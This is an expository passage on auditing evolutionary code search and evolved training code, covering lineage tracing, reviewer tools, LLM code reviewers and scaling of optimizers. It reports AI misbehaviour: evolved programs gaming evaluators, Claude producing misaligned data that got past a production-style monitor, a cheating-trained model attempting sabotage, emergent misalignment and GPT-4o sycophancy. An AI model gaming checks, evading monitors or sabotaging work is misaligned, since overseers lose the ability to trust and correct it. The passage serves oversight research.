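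A valid but poor result is harder to catch than an invalid one. If the system can score results quickly, it can run both the evolved program and the human-written one and keep the better result. For example, it could place language models on GPUs with the human-written rule, then give the much longer evolved rule a few seconds to find a better placement. The final placement could never score lower than the human-written rule's, although the score might leave out something the owners care about.

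Siboni and colleagues tested a similar idea by simulating four controllers for each job and keeping the best result. Four controllers from the same search run as the one that had stalled together completed 41 of the 42 new jobs, compared with 37 for that controller alone. Four from a different set of runs completed all 42. The hand-written controller completed 40, so falling back to it would not have been completely safe either.

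Fallbacks work only when the system can detect a failure before the result causes harm. A kernel that quickly returns slightly wrong numbers would not trigger a time limit, and a simple check for valid output might miss the error. The old program also needs regular testing, because it may go unused for months and then have to work immediately. Owners should record each time the fallback runs, because if it runs often, the system has largely gone back to the old program and they may not have noticed.

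## How much of an evolutionary run can a reviewer follow?

A reviewer can usually follow the few edits that lead from the baseline program to the winner, but not everything else an evolutionary run produces. Those edits can show what the final program can't, such as where a constant came from or which change first broke a rule. It is less clear how many faults human or language-model reviewers catch in such a record.

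### Tracing a winner's ancestors

Researchers in genetic programming kept complete records of programs' ancestry years before language models wrote the edits. In *Using Graph Databases to Explore the Dynamics of Genetic Programming Runs*, McPhee, Donatucci and Helmuth (2015) recorded every parent and child in a set of runs. They used a graph database, which stores the links between items, so it can quickly list all of a program's ancestors.

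McPhee, Finzel and colleagues then traced one small run almost instruction by instruction in *A detailed analysis of a PushGP run* (2016). The evolved program had to print a line of text with every space replaced by a line break, and return the number of non-space characters. The search succeeded after 20 generations, when the database held 21,000 programs. Thirteen of them passed all 200 training cases, and their family tree contained 394 programs.

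Most of the 394 did not matter much either. One winner had 194 instructions, which automatic simplification reduced to nine. Only 73 programs had passed on any of those nine (62 by another count in the paper). Four of the nine came from random mutations. Another four were already together, in the right order, in a random first-generation program that rarely gave a correct answer. The search chose another first-generation program as a parent 762 times, but none of that program's code reached the winner.

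Some of the decisive changes are not visible in the final program. At one point, an extra line break made every printed answer wrong by one character. A child program lost the instruction that added it, which corrected all 100 printing cases at once. Near the end, a program failed only the three cases with single-character inputs, because a stray instruction deleted the last character. A mutation stopped that instruction from running. An engineer who knew this history would retest single-character inputs after any later change, and would have good reason to deploy the nine-instruction version instead of the original.

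McPhee and colleagues did much of this tracing by hand and say it would not scale to larger runs. A program often contained several copies of the same instruction, so they sometimes had to judge which copy a child had inherited. They suggest giving every instruction its own ID. Longer runs also have much larger family trees. *Visualizing Genetic Programming Ancestries* (McPhee, Casale and colleagues, 2016) shows one successful program whose tree contains 22,435 programs.

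A family tree also leaves out programs that influenced a run but were not ancestors of the winner. For example, when a GenProg candidate deleted the files of correct answers, every other program got a perfect score, related or not. An auditor therefore needs to scan the whole record automatically for forbidden operations, as well as read the lineage closely.

### The edits in 121 runs

Searches that use language models usually produce fewer programs but more text per program. Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 search traces in a dataset called EvoTrace and wrote software, EvoReplay, to rerun parts of them. The runs used four frameworks and five language models on six mathematical problems and ten programming contest problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together the runs produced 10,672 unique programs. In a typical run, the language model produced about 535,000 tokens (words or parts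 of words), roughly the length of four novels.

EvoTrace includes the usual contents of a search trace and the details needed to rerun each program. Pelleriti and colleagues left out any trace they could not rerun against its original evaluator. Owners could apply the same rule to their own records, because an auditor can do much less with a log of scores alone.

The researchers sorted the edits into nine types. The examples below come from their traces, and the last column lists what a reviewer could do with each type.

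| Type of edit | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Change one constant slightly | Try nearby values |
| Local refinement | Add a bonus to a scoring formula | Find inputs where the bonus changes the choice |
| Architectural change | Replace a search over many sizes with a formula | Review as new code |
| Composition | Add a new kind of move to an existing search | Test it together with the old moves |
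| Efficiency | Replace a full sort with a partial one | Compare outputs with the parent's |
| Bug fix | Handle a helper function's failure | Check whether earlier ancestors had the bug |
| Pruning | Delete the final optimization phase | Find out what the deleted code protected against |
| Refactor | Move a definition | Compare outputs with the parent's |
| External dependency | Import two numerical libraries | Review and fix the library versions |

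A language model assigned the labels. A researcher labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two chose exactly the same set of labels for 74.5% of them. The model's labels are accurate enough to help a reviewer decide what to read first, but not to justify skipping an edit. About two-thirds of edits had more than one label, so a change that looks like routine tuning may also delete a phase of the program.

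Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of raising it were 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits as for other edits, and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. If one in five other edits raises the score, for example, an odds ratio of 1.61 means that about 29% of efficiency edits do. Edits that added or removed a library had the highest ratio, 3.58, but there were only 104 of them, and Pelleriti and colleagues report that this was the only label the model failed to assign reliably.

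A reviewer with little time could start with the architectural changes and new libraries, which add the most unfamiliar code. Constants still need some attention, because in Magellan's rule for shrinking programs, raising one penalty from 20 to 21 would trigger the arithmetic flaw.

Sorting the edits by score gain can mislead a reviewer, because a large gain may only mean that the parent program failed. The partial sort in the table showed an apparent gain of about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, almost exactly the largest signed 64-bit integer, so its parent had probably failed and received a placeholder score. The refactor gained 9,248 points, although a refactor should not change what a program does. It moved a definition ahead of the code that uses it, as C++ requires, so the parent probably did not compile. A reviewer should check that the parent ran before crediting an edit with an improvement.

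### Short lineages and returning lines

The winner's lineage had a median of four edits on the contest problems and six on the mathematical ones. The rest of the run was mostly dead ends. If each edit takes half an hour to review, a reviewer can follow a typical lineage in two or three hours, which is practical for code that a company plans to use widely.

A reviewer who reads only the lineage may not see where all the code in the winning program came from. The contest programs started from large baselines and hardly grew, so most of their code may predate the first edit. Prompts can include programs from outside the lineage, and the language model may borrow from them. EvoTrace stores the prompts, so a reviewer can look these programs up. Lineages could also be much longer in production systems, since AlphaEvolve uses thousands of samples, while these runs had 100 rounds.

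In a typical run, about 30% of added lines brought back something the same lineage had deleted. According to an appendix, this figure includes lines where only a number, a comment or the spacing had changed, although Pelleriti and colleagues describe the lines as exact copies. In one run, the search changed a constant from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value within five rounds, then deleted and restored it again. The share of returning lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

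Software can find these lines easily, so a reviewer does not have to treat each reappearance as a new idea. But if an engineer deletes a faulty line and restarts the search, the language model may write it again, perhaps because an old program in the prompt still contains it. The engineer should therefore correct the code and also add a test for the fault to the evaluator.

### Rerunning a breakthrough

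For each of 36 moments when a run reached a new best score, Pelleriti and colleagues sent the original prompt to a language model ten more times. The programs it returned almost always ran but almost never matched the original program. Their scores were typically 76% of the original's.

An auditor therefore cannot confirm where a program came from by running its prompt again. The owners have to save the program itself. If they lose it and generate a replacement, they will have a different program that needs its own audit, even if the two score equally well.

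Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the score gains are broadly reproducible, but the 76% does not establish this because it compares total scores, not gains. If a parent scores 90 and its child scores 100, a replay that scores 76 recovers 76% of the child's score but is worse than the parent. In one of the paper's examples, replays reached 96% of the original score, and the researchers label the pattern "parent-revert", which suggests that the replays had gone back to the parent's approach. Some decline is also normal, because the researchers picked prompts that had already produced an unusually good program. A better measure would be how often a replay beats the parent.

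### Could tuning have done the same?

EvoReplay can also test how much of a result depends on a program's constants. A language model selects up to eight constants in a program from the middle of a run and proposes a range for each. The software then tries 24 combinations of values, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. It picks the first eight combinations at random and the other 16 using a statistical model of the results so far.

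Tuning improved 22 of 36 mid-run programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The tuned version did at least as well as the best program from the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases where the researchers compared the two. In one run, the task was to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three was as large as possible. The run scored 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of it gave 0.886.

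An auditor can therefore ask the owners whether an earlier program would do as well as the best one if someone tuned it. On the mathematical tasks, the best programs were typically a third longer than the baseline and had 70% more numeric constants. If an earlier program can match the best one, the owners can avoid some of that growth. EvoReplay also gathers the tuned constants into one labelled block, which makes them easier to find and change.

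The mid-run programs already contained structural improvements from the search, so the experiment does not show that tuning could replace the search altogether. The experiment also covered only the mathematical tasks. Tuning uses the same evaluator as the search, so it can overfit in the same way and needs its own held-out test.

### Which ancestor should the owners deploy?

Pelleriti and colleagues used the contest problems' hidden tests to check whether improvements in the public score were real. They rescored the chain of best programs from 30 runs.

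| Framework | Runs | Improved on hidden tests | Got worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, although these counts put three above that level. Some declines were as small as one rating point, but three were severe (489, 1,610 and 1,995 points). On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points on the hidden tests while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. An auditor therefore can't approve a framework once and trust whatever it produces.

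If the owners have saved the whole lineage, they can also look for the point where the hidden score began to fall and deploy an earlier program. They would then need new hidden tests to estimate how well that program will do.

### How mathematicians follow AlphaEvolve

Production runs can be far larger than those in EvoTrace. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. A run can last several days and generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Reading 20,000 programs of 1,000 lines each, at 1,000 lines an hour, would take one person about ten working years. Much of that code would be repeated, but even the differences would be too much for one person to read.

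The mathematicians mostly did not try to read the code. They watched the chart of the best score, where a jump might indicate a new strategy and a series of tiny gains might be chance or rounding error. They also looked at pictures of the mathematical objects the programs produced. Some let a run continue after a good result to see whether a simpler program would reach it too. A language model's summaries were vague but helped users decide which programs to open.

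These habits exposed a lot of false progress. One user said that when a run seemed to be doing well, often "it was cheating". In one case, a program returned a new kind of list that redefined its own length, so the evaluator got the wrong number of items. An evaluator can block this trick by copying the items into an ordinary list and counting them itself. Before each experiment started, a language-model critic checked it for known loopholes, but reward hacking was still common.

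The evaluators also need review. An AI assistant wrote the first version of each experiment, including its evaluator, and some of the mathematicians rarely write code. One reported that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Another had trouble telling experiments apart. Before treating the evaluator as a statement of what the owners wanted, an auditor should find out whether any of them read it and which version the winning run used.

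Bäuerle and colleagues studied an interface that their own team at Google DeepMind had built, and they did not count how many false results users missed. Mathematicians also have an advantage over most owners of evolved code, because they can often check an object without examining the program that found it. The nearest equivalent for a scheduler might be a chart of waiting times for different kinds of jobs. That could reveal a rule that disadvantages one group of users, but not a crash on an untested input.

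### Does a better display help?

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for following evolutionary runs. It draws the run as a circular tree, marks the best programs, compares their strategies and includes a chat assistant that explains the code. Users can also steer the search by suggesting a change, merging two programs or banning one from becoming a parent.

Reviewers need help following even small runs. When Liang and colleagues showed eight engineers and researchers a run of about 50 programs in an existing interface, several felt overwhelmed. One expert who used that interface regularly had been copying code into ChatGPT to find out what it did.

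Twelve people then tried both interfaces, again with trees of about 50 programs. With EvoMaestro, their median ratings for understanding the run rose from 5 to 6 out of 7, and their overall workload fell from 4.25 to 3.08 on a seven-point scale. The chat assistant was the most popular feature, but the older interface didn't have one, so the study can't separate the assistant's effect from that of the new display.

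These results do not establish that the participants found more faults. They had 15 minutes, or about 18 seconds per program, for several tasks, one of which was to identify programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. Liang and colleagues do not report how many answers were right. Participants' median rating of their own success was the same for both interfaces. A person can also feel well informed after reading an explanation that is wrong, as some of EvoSpeak's were.

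A display that draws reviewers' attention to some programs also draws it away from others. By default, EvoMaestro highlights a program if its score is at least 15% better than its parent's. This should catch a sudden exploit, but a flaw that adds 2% at each step could raise the score by nearly 15% in seven steps without triggering a highlight. Users can lower the threshold, though they will then have more programs to check.

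In a longer demonstration, an expert who co-wrote the paper spent about 16 hours over seven days on a network-routing problem, in a run that produced more than 200 programs. The expert noticed something that could not be seen from the score alone: the best programs used at most 20 of the 50 seconds they were allowed. The expert suggested that the next program keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. But the change also removed most of the safety margin, so the program might not finish in time on a slower machine.

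### How much attention do people still give?

Some evidence suggests that people are giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects produced more code, but people wrote fewer review comments per line, and the rate was far lower for code from automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting.

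Reviewers may still be spending more time on each change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Both findings can be true if changes have become longer. For example, a change that is three times as long and takes twice as long to review gets a third less time per line.

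*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which could mean that they were more careful or that the code was harder to follow. Developers adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did. If a model's review comments feed back into an evolutionary search, they could therefore add to the program's growth and make it even harder to read.

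Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people as well as code. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research work, such as a change to a training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Together they must thoroughly understand its design, what the code does and how they produced it. If they fail, they must pause the work, and any release that depends on it, until they can show that they understand it. Whoever directed the work is accountable for all of it, including any part an AI did.

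For evolved code, this would at least require someone to read the winning program and its evaluator before the meeting. The audit would not uncover facts that nobody knows. The researchers who discovered Lion could have explained every line of its update in 2023, but they did not know that weight decay put a hard limit on the weights. Bodkin and colleagues do not expect contributors to explain the root causes of a trained model's behaviour, since the industry as a whole struggles to do so.

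### Language models as reviewers

If people cannot keep up, a language model can read every edit. Shen and colleagues tested how well this works on 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a widely used web framework. All the changes passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. Three current Claude models reviewed every change at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The models had the written problem description and could run the code and write their own tests.

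| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. A rejection is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but an acceptance provides little reassurance. If one change in six is wrong before review, about one in nine accepted changes will still be wrong. If half the top programs in an evolutionary search were wrong, as might happen with a weak evaluator, the same error rates would leave 39% of the accepted programs wrong.

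The true accuracy may be higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the problem description may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so a reviewer could have been right to accept them. When Shen and colleagues left out these 32 changes, they could no longer establish that greater effort helped any of the models. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product includes automatic code review, although the results do little to promote it.

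Reviewing an evolved program could be harder than reviewing these changes, because the reviewer may know only that an edit raised the score, whereas a Django reviewer knows what problem a change is meant to solve. Owners can help by giving the reviewer a written list of requirements and invariants. Reviewing every edit is also cheap. The Opus reviews cost about nine cents each on average, so a model could review every edit in a 100-round run for around $9.

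### When the reviewer resembles the author

A reviewer is most useful when it can catch faults that the author tends to miss. Suppose two reviewers each miss 45% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 20%, but if they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. For example, a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code may have learned the same wrong assumption about a library and accept code that relies on it.

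Shen and colleagues did not test whether a reviewer misses more faults in code by a related model, and the changes in their study came from many different agents. They cite research showing that language models favour their own answers when grading open-ended text, but preferring a piece of writing is different from missing a bug. Human programmers' separately written versions of a program often failed in similar ways, which is a reason for caution but does not provide an estimate for related models.

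The same concern applies to some of the research on these systems. Claude models judged whether the Claude reviewers had named the right defect, and no person validated those judgements. In EvoTrace, a DeepSeek model labelled the edits, many of which another DeepSeek model had written. But a researcher checked a sample without seeing the model's labels.

An owner could use a reviewer model from a different developer, though the two developers' models may still have learned from much of the same code. A more important safeguard is for the reviewer to produce something a computer can check, such as an input that makes the program fail, because that failure is real whichever model found it. When the reviewer finds nothing, there is nothing to check, so owners still need to know how often it misses a fault.

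### Smaller edits and planted faults

Reviewers will probably do better with smaller edits, because a change that affects five parts of a program creates ten pairs of parts that might interact badly, while a change that affects 50 parts creates 1,225. Larger programs also seem to need more review, since Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps between visible and hidden scores in them. But the EvoTrace and EvoMaestro studies did not measure how well reviewers find faults in small or large edits, so they provide no basis for setting a safe maximum size.

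Splitting a change across several edits can also hide a fault. The evolved expert-balancing rule crashed because a list and the loop that read it had different limits. A reviewer who saw the list in one edit and the loop in another might have approved both. So after reviewing a lineage one edit at a time, someone should also read the winning algorithm as a whole and compare it with the baseline.

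Owners can measure how well their reviewers detect faults by planting some. An engineer would add known faults to edits of different sizes from old traces, then mix these with unaltered edits. Reviewers would work under their usual time limits without knowing which edits contained planted faults. If they found 30 of 40, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The unaltered edits would show how often reviewers raised false alarms.

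Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal, oversight red-teaming, in which an organization directs an AI system to subvert the organization's own research and checks whether its safeguards detect it. For evolved code, the planted faults should include ordinary mistakes as well as sabotage, and should resemble faults that real searches have produced, such as a false comment, a missing limit or a table of stored answers. Even then, a good result would apply mainly to the kinds of fault the engineer thought to plant.

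## What changes when the evolved code trains an AI system?

When evolved code trains an AI system, a reviewer can understand every line and still not know what the trained model will do. The code specifies how each training step changes the model's weights. But the final weights also depend on the data, the random starting point and the rest of the training program, and nobody can work out the result by hand. To find out how the model behaves, the owners have to train it and test it, which costs far more than a code review.

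### From a line of code to a model's behaviour

Suppose a search evolves a filter for the web pages in a model's training data. The winning version drops any page where more than 40% of lines have fewer than five words. The table traces the effects of this hypothetical filter through to the finished model.

| Stage | What happens | What a code reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The new rule replaces the old one | Exactly what the rule does |
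| Data | The filter drops some pages and keeps others | Which pages it drops, by running it on a sample |
| Pretraining (the first and longest stage) | The optimizer adjusts billions of weights over many thousands of steps | The formula for one step, but not where all the steps lead |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Further training changes the weights again | The code for these stages, but not whether they undo or amplify the filter's effect |
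| Use | The model answers people's prompts | Nothing, without testing the model |

The rule probably won the search because it removes menus and advertisements. A reviewer who runs it will notice that it also removes poems and film scripts. The reviewer still won't know whether the model will write worse dialogue, because the model might learn enough from novels, or fine-tuning might make up for the loss.

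A new optimizer or loss function takes effect later, when the weights start to change, but the result is no easier to predict. Lion's three lines are enough to calculate how a weight moves for a given gradient. But the gradient depends on all the other weights and on the data in that step, so calculating how the weight moves over a whole training run requires doing the training.

### Speedups that shrink as models grow

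Searches usually score candidates on small models. The compute needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Developers tend to increase both together, so a model with ten times as many parameters takes about 100 times as much compute to train. A team that can test 1,000 candidates on a small model could test about ten on the larger one with the same compute.

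*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examines whether new optimizers keep their advantage as models grow. The researchers compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including Lion, on language models with 130 million to 520 million parameters, and tested a few of the strongest at up to 1.2 billion. The main tests used 20 to 160 training tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly helped, and repeated this until nothing improved. They then used the results to predict good settings for the largest models.

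They measured an optimizer's speedup by how much data it needed to reach the same loss as AdamW. If it needs 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4x. Earlier papers had often claimed 2x, but against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer exceeded 1.4x, and the best speedups fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, models trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW, so the remaining speedup brought no visible benefit. Lion stayed close to AdamW but fell further behind as models grew.

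Weak baselines explain many of the earlier claims. Several papers had compared their optimizers with AdamW at the learning rate from an old recipe, and changing that setting alone made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. An evolutionary search could produce the same false gain. For example, an edit that doubles the size of every update only doubles the learning rate, which the owners could have done without a new optimizer. A reviewer can sometimes spot this by reading the code.

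Later studies suggest that the speedup does not have to shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup that stayed near 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and weight decay were adjusted to model size. With the wrong adjustment, it quickly disappeared. The paper also notes that a 2% change in loss can change the estimated compute by 40%, so a small tuning error can create or hide a large speedup. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) again found a gain of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but holding the overall size of each weight matrix constant raised it to 20–30%.

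Tuning can still account for most of an apparent gain. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined one reported improvement to Muon's weight decay and found that, at small scale, about 90% of the gain disappeared once the older version was tuned as carefully. The remaining gain grew with model size.

At much larger scale, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and a related optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW on models with up to 72 billion parameters, especially when each step used a very large amount of data. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), optimizers of this kind have begun to replace AdamW, including in the frontier-scale model DeepSeek-V4.

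The 2025 comparison had extrapolated its results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. No later study repeated exactly that case, but the larger tests point the other way. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, explain why such forecasts are fragile. Researchers usually predict the loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D with the formula

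loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

and fit its five constants to small training runs. When Volkova and colleagues did this for AdamW, the estimate for A was 4,966, give or take 4,612. Very different pairs of A and α fitted the small runs almost equally well. The forecasts became more reliable when all the optimizers shared the five constants and each had only two numbers of its own, one for how efficiently it used parameters and one for data.

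These studies show that an optimizer's advantage can depend on model size and on settings outside its update rule. A search that scores only small models can't select for performance on large ones. People designed nearly all the optimizers in these studies, so the results don't show how evolved ones would perform in general.

### A lower loss and a worse model

A training change can improve the score used to select it and still make the final model worse. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every amount of data tested. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on new tasks and measured how well they learned those tasks and how much of their earlier training they forgot. The Muon models did better on both measures when there was little pretraining data, but the AdamW models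 did better on both when there was enough.

AdamW overtook Muon on a set of mathematics questions at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 tokens per parameter for models with 600 million parameters. A search that scored optimizers by pretraining loss would have kept selecting Muon.

Li and colleagues traced the reversal to how clearly a model separates the right answer from the wrong ones. They measure this by subtracting the wrong answers' average score from the right answer's score, then dividing by the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores. If the right answer scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means that fine-tuning is less likely to push a wrong answer above the right one. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio when data was scarce, while those trained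 with AdamW had the higher ratio when data was plentiful.

They also proved that, in a simplified memory model, plain gradient descent gains on Muon by this measure as the number of facts to store grows. The proof covers a single training step and does not include AdamW. It helps explain the direction of the change but can't predict how much data a real model needs before the order reverses.

*Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that Muon keeps a roughly constant advantage over AdamW as pretraining gets longer, needing 1.4 to 1.7 times fewer tokens. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who also found that Muon stayed ahead in pretraining. The winner can also depend on whether researchers compare optimizers by data or by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every main comparison that used equal amounts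 of data, but AdamW won on language models when the researchers counted training time. Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time.

Developers can include later training in the evaluation. Watts, Li and colleagues (*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026) looked for pretraining methods whose results last through further changes to the weights. In an existing one-billion-parameter model, a short extra training phase reduced forgetting after mathematics fine-tuning by 31%.

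### Behaviour that nobody measured

Loss and benchmark scores also leave out much of how a model behaves. The most worrying example is misalignment, in which a model acts in harmful ways its developers did not intend. In an earlier study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment spreads from a narrow task to general behaviour under many conditions, including reinforcement learning.

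Training code doesn't specify how a model will generalize from its examples. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour could learn to behave badly only in that setting (the narrow solution) or everywhere (the general solution). *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that training tends to find the general solution because it reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations. The model learned the narrow solution when the loss included a penalty for changing its answers in other settings. A reviewer would see that penalty if it were in the code, but would have no obvious reason to notice if it were missing.

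Screening the training data does not reliably prevent the problem. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and also get past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. Anthropic also has other defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models.

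This experiment concerns data, so applying its result to evolved code is an inference. If a company evolves a program that selects or generates training data, and includes a safety screen in the evaluator, the search may find a program whose data passes the screen without being safe. The main difference is that Claude was instructed to cause misalignment, while an ordinary search would have to come across such data by accident. The experiment therefore shows that harmful data can pass this kind of screen, but not how often that would happen unintentionally.

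Evolved code that grades a model during reinforcement learning could do harm more directly. A flawed grader can reward the model for cheating thousands of times, whereas a flaw in an ordinary evaluator may produce one bad program. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans described a model that Anthropic's training had taught to cheat on coding tasks. Its misbehaviour spread, and when researchers used it for safety work on a real codebase, it attempted sabotage.

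### Changes that interact

Training changes that each pass review can still cause a problem together. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) measured this for training data. They told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They also collected lists the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. They then trained copies of the original model on these lists and asked the copies everyday questions.

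| Training data | German answers to prompts that mention Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 lists from the model told to use German | 0% |
| 30,000 ordinary lists | 0% |
| 5,000 lists from the model told to use German and 100,000 ordinary lists | 72% |

Prompts with other names got no German answers. A likely explanation is that in the first set, every example contains both the number task and the name, so the data don't separate their effects. The ordinary lists contain the task without the name, which lets the model link German to "Michael".

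The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues added clean answers to examples of cheating, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the instructions that had accompanied the cheating, but did not rise under ordinary instructions. A reviewer who tested each dataset separately, or tested the combination only with ordinary instructions, would have approved the data.

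The optimizers used for pretraining and fine-tuning can also interact. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that a model forgets less when both stages use the same optimizer. Li and colleagues found this for models pretrained with AdamW, but neither optimizer was consistently better for fine-tuning models pretrained with Muon. The right optimizer for fine-tuning may therefore depend on the one another team chose for pretraining months earlier.

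The cause of the best-known production case is less certain. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of each change.

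Small losses could also build up even if the changes don't interact, just as repeated replacements can gradually slow a program. If a release test misses drops of less than one point in a safety score, ten changes that each lower the score by 0.4 points would all pass, despite a total drop of four points. The owners should therefore also compare each release with a fixed older model.

Another concern is that a flawed model may write the next round of training code. AlphaEvolve has already shortened the training of Gemini, the family of models that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. That change affected speed and should have altered the model's behaviour little, if at all. Evolved code could in theory pass a behavioural flaw from one round to the next, but this has not been demonstrated.

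The closest evidence is again about data. The number lists passed a preference for German from one model to another even though they contained no German, but this kind of transfer depends on both models starting from the same weights. A few hundred lines of code probably carry much less of a model's character than thousands of its answers do. A model would more plausibly pass on its character through an evolved program that has it write training data for its successor.

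### Does ordinary research have the same gaps?

Much of this evidence comes from changes that people designed. People also designed AdamW, and nobody could predict a model's behaviour by reading it. Engineers made the GPT-4o update. According to the 2025 optimizer study, fair tuning is "not the norm, but rather the exception" in optimizer research. One could reasonably argue that evolved training code needs the same checks as any other training code, and that singling it out would let weak human-written methods escape scrutiny.

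Those checks are necessary, but automated search makes passing them less reliable as evidence. Wen and colleagues compared ten alternatives with AdamW, while the search that found Lion generated hundreds of thousands of programs. With so many candidates, the winner is more likely to have scored best because of noise or some peculiarity of the small test models. A search can also adapt to a safety check that is applied repeatedly, as Claude did with the monitor.

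Human designers usually have a reason to expect a change to work, and other researchers can test that reason in new settings. A search may provide only a score for each change, and it can produce changes faster than anyone can study the resulting models.

On the other hand, automation makes careful testing less work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that searched for ways to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy in small models. Each candidate method took about 30 minutes on one GPU and had to improve safety scores while preserving capabilities. The best method for reducing deception outperformed experienced researchers' ideas and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The same automation could run many of the checks that a training change needs.

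### What to add to a code audit

Four additions would cover much of what a code review misses: testing models trained with and without the change, removing one change at a time, increasing scale in stages, and keeping the ability to restore the earlier version. To compare how much compute these need, suppose a full-size training run uses 100 units and a test model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data uses one.

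**Before-and-after tests.** The owners train models with the old code and the new code, keep everything else the same, and compare the models' behaviour. Three runs with each version at the smaller size take six units, plus whatever the tests take. The tests should cover behaviour that the search did not score. They should also include prompts that resemble the training material, because some of the hidden behaviour described above appeared only with such prompts. The owners should repeat the tests after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can reverse how the two versions rank.

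This can take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues needed nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, about 50 per pretrained model, to map where AdamW overtakes Muon. An audit of one change needs far fewer runs, but a single fine-tuning run could easily be misleading.

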